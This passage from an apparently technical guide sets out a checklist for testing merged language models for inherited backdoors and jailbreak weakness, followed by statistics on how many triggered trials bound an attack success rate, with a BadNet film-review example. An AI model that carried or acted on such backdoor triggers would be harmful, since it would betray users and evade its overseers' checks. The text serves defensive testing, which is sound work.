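1. Record where each model came from, its base model and its licence. Compare the task vectors' lengths and directions to find models that might dominate the merge or share an origin.
2. Test the merged model and the originals on every skill that matters. For medical use, Song and Zheng's concerns suggest adding tests of factual accuracy and of how well the model expresses uncertainty.
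3. Give all the models the same harmful requests, both plain and with jailbreaks, and the same harmless requests that sound dangerous.
4. Test any known triggers, compare the results with a clean model's, and read a sample of the answers.
5. Plant several kinds of backdoor in copies of one model, repeat the merge with each copy, and measure what remains.
6. Repeat the relevant tests after any further training.

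The number of triggered prompts limits how low an attack success rate steps 4 and 5 can detect. If the true attack success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. A tester who sees no successes in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%.

| Trials with no successes | Upper limit on the rate, with 95% confidence |
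|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One success in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the tester would need 473 trials with no more than one success. The trials should use different prompts, chosen at random from the kind the model will receive. The limit applies only to the trigger tested.

Classifiers often need more trials, because even a clean model sometimes gives the attacker's label. Suppose the rate is 12.7% for the merged model and 8.6% for the clean model, as for BadNet in the film-review test. With 300 separate reviews for each model, the difference of 4.1 points has a margin of error of about 4.9 points, so it could be due to chance. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,800 reviews per model.
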